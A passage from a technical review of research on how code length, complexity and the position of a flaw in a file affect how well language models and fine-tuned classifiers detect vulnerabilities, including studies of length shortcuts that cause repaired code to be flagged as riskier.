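To test the effect of length alone, researchers have to add tokens that don't distract the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this in stages. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the material needed to answer each question and the question itself. They first used essays as filler, then whitespace. In a third version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the original short problem, with the material and the question up to 30,000 positions apart. In a separate test, they asked the models to copy out the material and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct.

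The coding task was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which the model writes a function from a description. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of two small open models solved. The baseline rows have no filler, and the other rows have 30,000 filler tokens.

| Filler | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 34.8 |
| Essays between description and instruction | 9.7 | 0.0 |
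| Whitespace between them | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| Masked filler between them | 7.3 | 26.9 |
| Whitespace before both | 39.0 | 25.0 |

With essays as filler, Mistral solved none of the problems, although it copied them exactly more often than before (91.0% against 81.5%). Using whitespace instead or masking the filler removed most of this loss, leaving 8 to 11 points, so the content of the filler mattered more for Mistral than its length. Llama did worse with masked filler than with essays, which is hard to explain if masking only removes a distraction. The gap left by masking is an unusual input and may itself hurt performance.

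Du and colleagues report overall losses of 13.9% to 85%. The upper figure is for Llama on a task that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. Accuracy fell by 85 percentage points, from 96% to 11%. However, the filler was essays, and exact copying fell too, by 17 points, so length alone may not explain the whole drop. With masked filler, the loss on that task was 50 points.

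The multiple-choice test MMLU, where the model answers with the number of one of four options, is a cleaner case and closer to classification. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama copied the problems as accurately as before, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. With masked filler, it fell from 62.8% to 41.7%. Attention dilution cannot explain the second loss, since masked tokens receive no attention. The researchers point to a bias, acquired in training, toward certain positions. Chen and colleagues suspected something similar when their guardrails lost 18 points on inputs made up entirely of unsafe text.

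Even so, no version of the experiment isolates length. Whitespace still takes attention away from the problem, and masking still leaves the parts of the problem far apart, so "sheer length" covers at least two effects.

Input size also matters for code classifiers. The shortest masked filler had 3,750 tokens, more than a typical web-application file, and lowered the two models' HumanEval scores by 5.5 and 7.3 points, or 9 and 12 problems. Larger models lost less even at the full length of 30,000 whitespace tokens, where GPT-4o fell from 68.3% to 65.2% on HumanEval and Gemini 2.0 from 86.0% to 84.2%. Length alone is therefore unlikely to make a strong model miss a flaw in a function of a few hundred tokens, but it could matter more in packages and repositories.

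### Complexity and repetition

Researchers often measure complexity by counting branches, but this count predicts little about model accuracy. *CodeGlance* (2026) found that accuracy on CRUXEval hardly changed with the number of independent paths through a function, but fell as the function took more steps to run. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), the programs that models simulated correctly were structurally more complex than those they got wrong, and the number of lines made no significant difference. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) counted only the decisions a program makes on a given input. Accuracy fell as this count rose, but the correlation was weak (−0.129), and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not decline.

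Difficulty seems to depend on how much a model must work out step by step, as in the countdown program that Mistral Large 3 failed on. But predicting an output requires following only one path through the code, for one input. A classifier has to rule out harm on every path before calling a function safe, so the number of branches could matter more for classification than these results suggest.

In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined both length and complexity in real malicious code. They collected 634 malicious scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript and asked ten models to extract the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names that would help a defender trace the attack. The recent JavaScript samples averaged 325,600 tokens. To gauge complexity, the researchers measured how far the compression program gzip could shrink each script, since repetitive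 code compresses better than encoded or varied code.

Script length had a clearer effect than compressibility. On longer scripts, models more often failed to return a usable answer, and they found fewer of the indicators that a simple pattern search misses. Qwen3-Coder-480B returned well-formed answers at most lengths, but its recall still declined. Very repetitive scripts, which compress well, led to slightly more failed answers. Recall tended to be somewhat higher on scripts that compress poorly, the opposite of what one would expect if dense code were the main difficulty.

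Compressibility is a poor measure of complexity, however. A long encoded string hardly compresses, but decoding it may take only one standard operation. Kim and colleagues got a much stronger result when they sorted the indicators by the work needed to recover them. GPT-5.6 Terra found 91.7% of those in plain text, 69.9% of those hidden behind two standard operations, and 19.0% of those hidden behind three or more, though there were only 21 with three or more. It found 35.4% of the 1,230 whose recovery depended on the script's own logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89.4% on plain-text indicators to 46.1% on those that depended on the script's logic.

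In both comparisons, the scripts differ in more than one property at once. The researchers also split scripts that exceeded a model's context window and merged the findings from the parts, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from splitting.

The failed answers apply most directly to classification, since a classifier also has to return a readable verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give a readable answer on 56.1% of the recent JavaScript samples, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The drop in recall applies less directly, because a model can recognise a script as malicious without decoding the address it contacts, and heavy obfuscation is itself a warning sign. All 634 scripts are malicious, so they can't show whether length or complexity causes false alarms.

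### What tests on vulnerability classifiers can separate

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the content of added code matters, not only its amount. The researchers gave four models vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, alone, with the functions they call (callees), or with the functions that call them (callers). For C, either addition roughly doubled the average prompt, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers.

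GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 73.8% of 237 functions when given them alone and 54.0% when given the same functions with their callees. Adding callers had little effect: on 221 functions, recall went from 70.6% to 69.2%. On the 129 functions tested with both additions, recall was 46.5% with callees and 68.2% with callers. The two sets of prompts had similar average lengths, so length can hardly explain the 22-point gap. The gap may arise because callees contain checks that make the target look protected, but the experiment did not test this. GPT-5 Mini's recall fell significantly only when callers were added, from 87.8% to 77.0%.

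Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change, but this is limited evidence that they handle extra code well. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flags everything would score 100% with or without extra code, and these two flagged more than 92% in every condition. The added functions were also related to the target. Lira and colleagues had expected them to help, and some flaws can't be detected without them.

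No equivalent of the masking experiment exists for vulnerability labels. The closest test of sheer length in a code classifier is the comment padding in the SerenityOS case, which covers only one function.

Complexity is the hardest cause to isolate, because it can change a classifier's verdict without making the code harder to understand. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) found that a conventional classifier given only simple code metrics performed on par with the best language models, and that the best of those models depended causally on the same metrics. If a model flags functions more often as they become more complex, its recall can rise while its reasoning gets worse. Testing complexity therefore requires rewriting both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code in a more convoluted form, keeping their length equal, and checking whether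 the classifier can still tell them apart.

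## More missed flaws in longer programs and later in the file

Most of the evidence on program length and vulnerability labels comes from studies that give a classifier many programs, group its answers by program size, and count the errors in each group. These studies can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity, but they show which errors become more common as programs get longer. In the most careful comparison of this kind, longer programs had many more missed flaws but few extra false alarms.

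Bayer and colleagues took their programs from SV-COMP 2025, a yearly competition for tools that check software by mathematical proof. Each of the 500 tasks pairs a C program with one of five properties: the program uses memory correctly, keeps signed integers within range, always finishes, never reaches a marked error function, or has no data races (two threads using the same memory at once without coordination, at least one of them writing). The model predicts whether the property holds. Verification tools had already established the right answers, so these labels are far more reliable than labels inferred from repairs. The programs have 8 to 398 lines, with a median of 56. The researchers removed all comments, so a longer program contains more code.

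For each property, half of the tasks are violations, and the researchers also balanced the two answers within each length group. Otherwise, accuracy could change between groups merely because the mix of answers changed. An uneven mix can also make a model that misses most flaws look accurate. On programs of more than 100 lines, Mistral Large 3 confirmed 98.5% of the correct ones and caught 12.5% of the faulty ones. Those rates would give an accuracy of 81% in the original collection, where the property holds in about 80% of tasks. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, they give 55.5%, compared with 50% for always answering "holds".

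Bayer and colleagues ran each of 14 models four times. They report averages for all programs and for those of 101 to 400 lines, and the figures for shorter programs in this table are calculated from the difference between the two. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Property holds, up to 100 lines | Property holds, 101–400 lines | Property violated, up to 100 lines | Property violated, 101–400 lines |
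|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.7 | 88.8 | 92.2 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 67.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.6 | 73.5 | 88.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.9 | 97.4 | 62.2 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 59.2 | 12.5 |

All 14 models caught a smaller share of violations in the longer programs. Accuracy on correct programs changed by less than four points for 13 of them. The exception, GPT-OSS 20B, lost 14 points, so it also raised more false alarms. Larger size did not prevent the decline. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, did far worse than GPT-OSS 20B, with about 20 billion.

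The fall is steeper across narrower length groups, as in Qwen3-32B's drop from 90.0% to 32.1%, but it is not steady. Claude Opus 4.7 dipped to 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, but its average for the whole range up to 400 lines implies that it caught about 90% of violations in programs of 201 to 400 lines. A few unusually hard programs could produce the dip because the groups are small: the percentages imply 28 faulty programs of 101 to 200 lines and 20 of 201 to 400.

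The type of flaw also mattered. On programs of more than 100 lines, Qwen3-32B caught 5% of memory errors and 10% of integer overflows, compared with 39% and 52.5% over all lengths. Yet it caught 92.5% of the programs that might never finish, slightly more than its 88.5% over all lengths, and still recognised 94% of those that always finish. These figures are rough because there were about ten faulty programs per property. But if length made every type of flaw harder to detect, the model should also have missed more of the programs that might never finish. The difference may arise because a single loop can show that a program might never finish, while a memory error often depends on sizes and pointers set in several places.

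### How the models went wrong

Bayer and colleagues analyzed the errors in one run of each model, a total of 6,994 answers. The models gave 1,069 false negatives and 148 false positives, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Each answer was correct equally often in the test, so the ratio reflects a bias toward answering "holds". Only 57 answers were unreadable, so answers cut off by an output limit account for few of the errors.

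The researchers read some of the wrong answers and had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the full set into categories. It sorted the false negatives as follows.

| Failure | Number | Share | Property with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the case that triggers the flaw | 474 | 44% | Memory safety (186 of 273) |
| Found the flaw but explained it away | 292 | 27% | Data races (72 of 205) |
| Made a wrong step in the reasoning | 207 | 19% | Reaching the error function (79 of 241) |
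| Confused "can" with "must" | 84 | 8% | Termination (66 of 136) |
| Gave only a superficial analysis | 12 | 1% | Reaching the error function (11 of 241) |

One missed flaw is in a program that searches an array of 1,024 numbers for a zero. The program checks whether it has passed the end only after reading the next entry, so if the array contains no zero, it reads one entry too many. Qwen3-8B classified the program as safe in all eight attempts. Its reasoning in one attempt was that the array was a valid block of memory, with no mention of how far the index could go.

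Devstral 2 noticed that a program clears a 40-byte record by writing 41 zero bytes, but called this acceptable because the extra byte would still land on the stack, an area of memory that the program may use. The extra byte may well be harmless in practice, but writing it breaks the rule stated in the prompt. Mistral Large 3 assessed a loop that repeats until an arbitrary yes/no value comes up "yes". It answered that the loop will end because "yes" could come up at any point, but nothing guarantees that it ever will.

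Attention dilution can't easily explain the 292 flaws that models found and then dismissed, since a model that describes a flaw must have taken in the relevant lines. It could contribute to the flaws that models missed, but so could the number of cases a model has to check, which grows with every branch. The breakdown can't separate these explanations because it isn't divided by program length, and the worked examples are all short. The categories are also based on the models' written explanations, which may not match how they reached their verdicts, and the judge was one of the 14 models tested. Further training on execution traces raised Qwen3-8B's recall, but the model still caught fewer violations in longer programs.

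### Detected and missed functions

Many SV-COMP programs exist to challenge verification tools, so ordinary software could give different results. In *SECVULEVAL*, Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 300 C and C++ functions from real projects, 120 of them vulnerable. Each model worked as a chain of agents: one listed possible flaws, one requested definitions from elsewhere in the project, one gave a verdict and one checked it. For each model, they then compared the lengths of the vulnerable functions it detected with the lengths of those it missed.

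| Model | Median lines, detected | Median lines, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 33 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 71 |
| Codestral-22B | 25 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 18 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 14 | 64 |

The researchers applied a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test to each model's results. The test ranks all the vulnerable functions by length and calculates how often chance alone would rank the detected ones at least as low as they were. The p-values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.017, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in length for any of the five models.

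The gaps do not prove that the models understood short functions better. Claude-3.7-Sonnet had a recall of 75.6% and a precision of 41.9%. On 120 vulnerable and 180 safe functions, those figures imply that it flagged about 70% of the safe functions, almost as often as it flagged the vulnerable ones. If it flags short functions more often whether or not they are vulnerable, the vulnerable functions it detects will be shorter than those it misses, even if it has recognized few real flaws. Comparing the lengths of the safe functions it flagged and cleared would test this, but Ahmed and colleagues report lengths only for the vulnerable ones.

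In *SoK*, by contrast, F1 rose with function length. *SoK* sorted functions from MegaVul, another collection of real vulnerabilities, into groups of 1–29, 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more lines. Each group had 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, so the share of vulnerable code can't explain the result. Across six models, the trend was statistically significant for both C and C++. *SoK* suggests that longer functions supply more context or more explicit signs of a flaw. But F1 on balanced data can also rise when a model flags more functions of both kinds, so the models may have flagged longer functions more often without judging them better.

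The evidence on length is mixed for single functions, and neither study reports both recall and the false positive rate at each length. Bayer and colleagues report both, so their result is stronger evidence, even though their programs are less typical.

### Moving one flaw through a file

Sovrano and colleagues tested whether a flaw's position in a file affects a model's ability to find it. They used 794 files from real projects, most of them written in PHP. Of these, 543 allowed cross-site scripting (an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code), 146 allowed SQL injection (an attacker slips commands into a database query), and 105 allowed path traversal (an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder). The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models. The prompt named the type of flaw to look for, and the model again had to copy a line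 that the repair had changed.

Even with that hint, the models missed many flaws. GPT-4 Turbo found 60.0% of the path traversal flaws but only 24.3% of the cross-site scripting flaws. The researchers then fitted logistic regressions for each model and type of flaw. If *p* is the probability of finding the flaw and *x* is either the size of the file or the number of characters before the flaw, the regression estimates *a* and *b* in

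ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*.

A negative *b* means the odds of finding the flaw shrink by a constant factor with each added character. *b* was negative for both size and position, and statistically significant in every case.

In real files, however, file size and flaw position are correlated, because a flaw can have 20,000 characters before it only if the file is longer than that. Most of the flaws in this collection fell within the first 10,000 characters. A longer file also has more lines, so a model that guesses at random which line is flawed is less likely to be right.

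The second experiment addressed this by moving the same flaw to different positions. The researchers chose five flaws of each type and isolated each one in a function of about 500 characters. They built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters and placed the function at every 500-character step, giving 8, 16, 32 and 50 positions. A packing algorithm arranged other functions from the flaw's original file or project so that the right amount of code came before and after the flaw. This produced 530 files per type of flaw, and each model classified every file five times.

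In the largest files, the models mostly found flaws near the beginning and missed those near the end. When the models pointed to wrong lines, those lines were spread fairly evenly through files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters, but clustered in roughly the first 6,000 characters of files of 16,000 and 25,000. The models were therefore still naming suspect lines in the longer files, but they seldom named lines near the end.

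This experiment gives stronger evidence than the first because the flaw stays the same, but it uses only 15 flaws. Hundreds of files built around the same five flaws are not hundreds of independent cases. Sovrano and colleagues also conclude that position matters more than size, because the regression lines for position were steeper. That comparison is less reliable because positions beyond 16,000 characters exist only in the largest files, so a regression on position alone picks up part of the effect of size. Comparing positions within files of one size avoids this problem, and models still miss more flaws toward the end of those files.

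### Why the end and not the middle

Research on ordinary text had suggested a different pattern, known as "lost in the middle", in which models use information in the middle of an input less well than information at the start or end. Chen and colleagues' guardrails showed this pattern too. The vulnerability prompt put the instructions first and the file last, so a flaw at the end of the file should have been in a favourable position, close to where the model began its answer.

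Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the models learned in training to predict flaws near the start of a file, using position in place of analysis. Flaws in real files tend to come early, and in the largest test files the models' wrong predictions were distributed much like the flaws in real files. The researchers also suggest that the models' training examples of vulnerability detection may have been mostly single functions, which would have given the models little training on the later parts of long files.

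Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked for a single faulty line. The code around the flaw came from the same project, so it may well contain other places where user input reaches a web page or a database. A model that picks the first plausible candidate will find early flaws and miss late ones, even if it does not treat flaws as more likely early in the file. When it is wrong, it will also name lines near the start, as these models did. This problem did not arise for the guardrails, because the researchers had removed any filler text that looked harmful.

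*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. It tested files with different numbers of flaws and found that models tend to stop after reporting a few. Qwen2.5-72B found 91.0% of the flaws in C files with one flaw, 54.8% in files with three, and 44.1% in files with five. A classifier that only has to label the whole file can stop at the first real flaw and still be correct. But in Sovrano and colleagues' experiment, a model that stopped at some other suspicious line would have been scored as missing the target.

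The two explanations predict different results for a long file whose early code handles no user input. A model that has learned where flaws usually appear would still miss the late ones, while a model that stops at the first candidate would find them. Sovrano and colleagues used whatever code the projects supplied, so their results fit both explanations.

### Newer models and larger projects

All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with vulnerability labels on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is fault localization, in which a model has to name the faulty line in a program that behaves incorrectly. The faults are ordinary bugs, and the model gets a description of what the program should do, so it doesn't have to decide whether something is wrong.

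In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,307 Python and Java programs and inserted simple faults, such as a loop that runs one step too far, at random places in each quarter of the program. Of the faults that ten models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the lines, 38% in the two middle quarters combined, and 6% in the last. If the faults were spread evenly, the models found those in the first quarter about nine times as often as those in the last, and did worse at the end than in the middle. Newer Claude and Gemini versions located only 1 to 2% more faults than their predecessors.

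Haroon and colleagues chose where to insert the faults, so the result can't come from where bugs lie in real programs. Each program had one inserted fault, and the description of the intended behaviour should help a model reject other candidates. Both points weaken the idea that models miss late flaws only because earlier lines look suspicious. But the models' successes were fragile. When the researchers made changes that left a program's behaviour intact, such as adding code that never runs or misleading comments, the models failed in 78% of cases to locate a fault they had previously found.

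*Order Matters!* (2024) tested the effect of position by reordering a program's methods before giving them to a model. Two models located faults in Java and Python projects more accurately when the faulty methods came first than when they came last, and repeated runs gave similar results. Because only the order changed, the gap can't be due to some faults being harder to find than others.

Some of the recent evidence on detecting security flaws in whole projects concerns difficult code rather than long code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examines why tools built on language models raise false alarms. The models often failed to follow execution through complex control structures and frequently overlooked code that makes untrusted input safe. Both problems can also arise in short files.

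The total size of a project may matter little. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) ran six models as agents on the source code of four plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. An agent chooses which files to open instead of receiving all the code in one prompt. Each plugin had one known vulnerability, and the researchers ran each of five prompts three times.

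| Type of flaw | Lines of PHP in the plugin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 12,156 | The three commercial models did better than the two Qwen models |
| Cross-site scripting | 17,462 | No model found it |
| Path traversal | 330,925 | Every model found it at least once |
| Remote code execution | 351,690 | The two Qwen models did better than the three commercial models |

The commercial models found the path traversal flaw with every prompt, though its plugin was nearly 19 times as large as the one whose flaw no model found. At even ten tokens per line, the larger plugin would exceed three million tokens, more than any of these models can take in at once. The agents must have selected parts to read, so their input was shorter than the plugin. Because each plugin had only one flaw, the effect of size can't be separated from that of the flaw's type or difficulty. Neef and colleagues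 also did not test whether a flaw's position within its file mattered.

### No position effect inside single functions

*SoK* provides the main evidence against a general position effect. For functions from MegaVul, it calculated the relative position of each line that the repair changed as (*i* − 0.5)/*N*, where *i* is the line's number and *N* is the number of lines in the function. Line 10 of a 40-line function has a position of about 0.24. It compared recall, averaged over six models, with the positions of the first changed line and the last one, and with the mean position of all changed lines. It repeated the analysis on functions whose changes were close together, because an average position means little when a repair changes lines at both ends of the function. None of these comparisons showed a systematic pattern.

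The difference in code length could explain why this result disagrees with the file experiments. A typical function in Sovrano and colleagues' collection has about 1,000 characters. In their file experiment, the models' wrong guesses leaned toward the start of the file only at 16,000 characters, with no clear lean at 4,000 or 8,000. Haroon and colleagues' programs average about 330 lines and 5,000 tokens, which is close to the largest of those files. A position effect that begins above 2,000 tokens would appear in both studies but not in most single functions.

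But the studies differ in scoring as well as scale. The two that found an effect required the model to name the right line. *SoK* accepted the answer "vulnerable" whatever part of the function had prompted it. Recall in *SoK* was also high, ranging from 79% to 91% across categories of flaw in C. A model that flags most functions will flag them wherever the flaw lies, so a yes/no test with such high recall can hide a real difference between early and late flaws. Sovrano and colleagues recorded both a yes/no answer and a line for every file. Rescoring only the yes/no answers, with the repaired versions moved through the same positions as a control, would show whether position affects the label or only the model's ability to locate the flaw.

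## More false alarms when length itself is read as a sign of danger

Most of the models that missed more flaws in longer programs were prompted chat models. A classifier fine-tuned on labelled functions can make the opposite error, because in most datasets of such functions, the long ones are more often vulnerable. If the classifier learns this pattern, it develops a length shortcut, meaning that it gives longer code a higher score whatever the code contains. It then raises false alarms on long safe functions and on functions that a developer has just made longer by repairing them.

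### How training produces the shortcut

Fine-tuning adjusts a classifier's scores to fit the training labels, and a function's length helps predict those labels. In PrimeVul's training data, the odds that a function is vulnerable are about 1 to 369 in the shortest fifth of functions and 1 to 10 in the longest fifth. If a classifier's only input were which of these two groups a function belonged to, it would fit the labels best by giving the long group a raw score 3.6 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds.

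It is reasonable to treat longer functions as more likely to be vulnerable, because they have more places for a mistake. A reviewer with many functions and little time would do well to start with the long ones. Bian and colleagues measured how well length predicts vulnerability using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. On PrimeVul's test set, length alone reached 0.813, fine-tuned CodeBERT reached 0.836, and a simple statistical model based on how often each identifier and symbol occurs reached 0.848.

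The researchers also compared each vulnerable function only with safe functions within about 5% of its length, which tests CodeBERT's reliance on length better than the similar AUROCs do. The AUROC for length alone necessarily fell to about chance, at 0.502, and CodeBERT's fell from 0.836 to 0.670. CodeBERT therefore gets some information from the code beyond its length, but far less than one would infer from 0.836. Among the safe test functions, the rank correlation between length and CodeBERT's score was 0.85. Label differences can't explain this correlation because all these functions are labeled safe, but longer functions may also contain more operations that look risky.

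### When the repair is longer than the flaw

Repairs usually add code, like the two checks in `read_name`. In 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs, the fixed version is longer than the vulnerable one, so a classifier that judged only by length, treating longer code as more dangerous, would give the fixed version the higher score in all of those pairs. Bian and colleagues call this error fix reversal. Their measure, PairRank, is the percentage of fix pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher score, with ties counting half. On 564 test pairs, PairRank was 13.6% for length alone and between 41.9% and 45.6% for four fine-tuned classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing.

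The errors were most common where the fix added the most code:

| Effect of the fix on length | Pairs | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 64 | 50.8% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 60.2% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% | 53.7% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| 2–5% longer | 89 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| 5–15% longer | 119 | 34.9% | 34.5% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| Over 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% | 28.0% | 31.9% | 19.2% |

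A fix that adds more tokens also changes more of the program, so the table can't settle which of the two matters. To separate them, Bian and colleagues write the classifier's score as *s*(*c*, *L*), where *c* is the content of the code and *L* its length. With a plus sign for the vulnerable version and a minus sign for the fixed one, the difference between the two scores is

*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁺) − *s*(*c*⁻, *L*⁻) = [*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻) − *s*(*c*⁻, *L*⁻)] + [*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁺) − *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻)].

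The first bracket, the content term, compares the two versions at the same length. The second, the length term, compares the vulnerable code with itself at two lengths. Both contain *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻), the score the vulnerable code would get if it were as long as the repair, and this score cancels out.

Suppose a classifier gives the vulnerable version a hypothetical score of 0.30, the fixed version 0.38, and the vulnerable version 0.45 when it is made as long as the fixed one. The content term is 0.45 − 0.38 = +0.07, so at equal length the classifier correctly scores the vulnerable version higher. The length term is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, which is larger in magnitude, so the total is −0.08. With an alarm threshold of 0.35, the classifier would miss the original vulnerable version and raise a false alarm on the fixed one.

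### Adding comments to the flawed version

The researchers estimated the middle quantity by padding vulnerable functions with comments. They selected 133 pairs in which the fix made the function longer and all changes lay within the first 500 tokens, so that truncation did not affect the results. The comments were sentences from unrelated safe functions, excluding any that mentioned checks, errors, bounds or similar matters. CodeBERT scored the padded copy higher than the original in about 98% of the pairs. The next table gives the PairRank for each kind of padding.

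| Comments added | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| To the vulnerable version, until both are equally long | 83% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| To the vulnerable version, twice as many | 91% | 59% | 70% | 89% |
| The same comments to both versions | 20% | 33% | 30% | 23% |

At equal length, CodeBERT and CodeT5 usually ranked the flawed code higher, so in most of these pairs the length term had been masking a correct content term. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT stayed near 50%, which means they barely separated flawed code from repaired code even without the difference in length.

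The last row can't show whether the difference in length or the comments themselves caused the change, although Bian and colleagues take it as evidence for length. If the wording of the comments raised the score, adding the same comments to both versions would raise both scores and leave the ranking mostly unchanged. The paper's tests with other kinds of padding are more informative. Comments made only of hyphens still raised CodeBERT's score in about 85% of pairs, but by less than real sentences did, and at equal length its PairRank was only 28%. CodeT5 reacted to hyphens at least as strongly as to real sentences (84%). Hyphens made almost no difference to GraphCodeBERT (24%, against 22% without padding). When the padding was unused variables, doubling the amount lowered GraphCodeBERT's PairRank from 48% to 31%.

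Token count alone therefore explains CodeT5's behavior fairly well but GraphCodeBERT's badly. Some classifiers may have learned something closer to "more ordinary text" than to "more tokens". The 133 pairs are also an extreme sample, since their PairRank before padding was far below the 42 to 46% for all test pairs.

### Training data that weaken the shortcut

CodeBERT behaved differently when Bian and colleagues trained it on BigVul, another collection of C and C++ functions. Its PairRank was 60.2%, and 82% for fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%. Two differences between the datasets could explain this. Vulnerable functions are only 6 times as common in BigVul's longest fifth as in its shortest, compared with 34 times in PrimeVul. BigVul's training data also include the fixed versions of 98% of its vulnerable functions as safe examples, compared with 78% in PrimeVul. These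 fixed versions closely resemble the vulnerable ones and are usually longer.

The researchers changed both properties, retrained CodeBERT and tested it on the same pairs as before.

| BigVul training data | PairRank, all pairs | PairRank, fixes adding over 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 82% |
| Vulnerable share rises more steeply with length | 52.7% | 61% |
| No fixed versions | 47.8% | 51% |
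| Both changes | 45.3% | 44% |

This is the best evidence on where the shortcut comes from, because the researchers manipulated the suspected causes directly. But those causes don't fully explain it. ReVeal, a smaller collection, has nearly the same properties as BigVul (7 times and 94%), yet CodeBERT's PairRank there was 47.4%, and 28% for the largest fixes. Each result also comes from only one training run. Still, the shortcut depends on how the model is trained. A version of CodeBERT that Bian and colleagues trained to resist it reached 59.4% on PrimeVul.

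### Other simple measures of code

Longer functions have more of nearly everything, including variables, loops and pointer operations, and a classifier could use any of these in place of length. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* examined 23 such counts, all computable from a function's syntax alone. A combination of conventional classifiers, given only these 23 numbers for each PrimeVul function, reached an F1 of 20.32 on a scale of 0 to 100. UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned language models, reached 20.69, a lead well within the variation between runs. Random guessing scored 4.42. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 metrics, but leaving out any one metric made little difference.

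Two classifiers can reach the same F1 in different ways, so the researchers looked for signs that the language models use the same information. A linear formula could predict the logarithm of the number of nodes in a function's syntax tree, a measure of size, from UniXcoder's internal representation of the function, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Giving the language models the 23 metrics changed their F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, so the models evidently either had this information already or did not benefit from it.

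To test for causation, the researchers applied real edits from each project's history. They recorded how much each edit changed the model's score and the 23 metrics, then fitted a linear formula to predict the score change from the metric changes. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's score changes, 38% in PDBERT's and 25% in LineVul's. These three models have about 125 million parameters each; for two models with about seven billion, the figure was close to zero. The researchers suspect that the larger models rely on other simple features, because they were no better at finding flaws.

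Calling this test "causal" overstates what it shows. An edit that adds three local variables also changes what the function does, and the formula attributes the effect of any such accompanying change to the metrics. Inserting comments comes closer to changing one property at a time. Still, the result suggests that the length shortcut is part of a wider reliance on the size and shape of code, which correcting for token count alone would not remove.

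### Reversals that length cannot explain

In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found fix reversal in pairs where the repair had not made the function longer. They compared several classifiers on 7,270 functions from 57 projects, 322 of them vulnerable. One was Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a probability without writing an explanation. The others were versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model. To see how much each score depended on length, they also calculated AUROC within five groups of functions of similar length. The last column gives the share of 271 fix pairs in which the vulnerable version scored higher, with ties counting half.

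| Scoring method | AUROC, all functions | AUROC within length groups | Fix pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token length | 0.688 | 0.558 | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.640 | 0.580 | 39.5% |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on labels | 0.804 | 0.767 | 32.8% |
| Cyber-JEV | 0.814 | 0.768 | 47.6% |

Zhao and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that Cyber-JEV curbs the bias toward long functions they see in Jev. They infer that bias from Jev's drop from 0.743 to 0.706, a loss of 0.037, but Cyber-JEV's score drops by 0.046. Some drop is expected from any classifier that gives length the modest weight it deserves. The column does show that the better classifiers keep most of their skill when length can help very little.

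The results on the fix pairs are more troubling. The model fine-tuned on labels had a high AUROC, yet it scored the repaired version as more dangerous in about two thirds of the pairs. A length shortcut does not seem to explain this reversal, which persisted in the 51 pairs where the repair did not add length. The model's training data also offered little basis for learning such a shortcut, since length alone had an AUROC of just 0.552 there. Qwen3.5-4B already got most pairs wrong before any fine-tuning.

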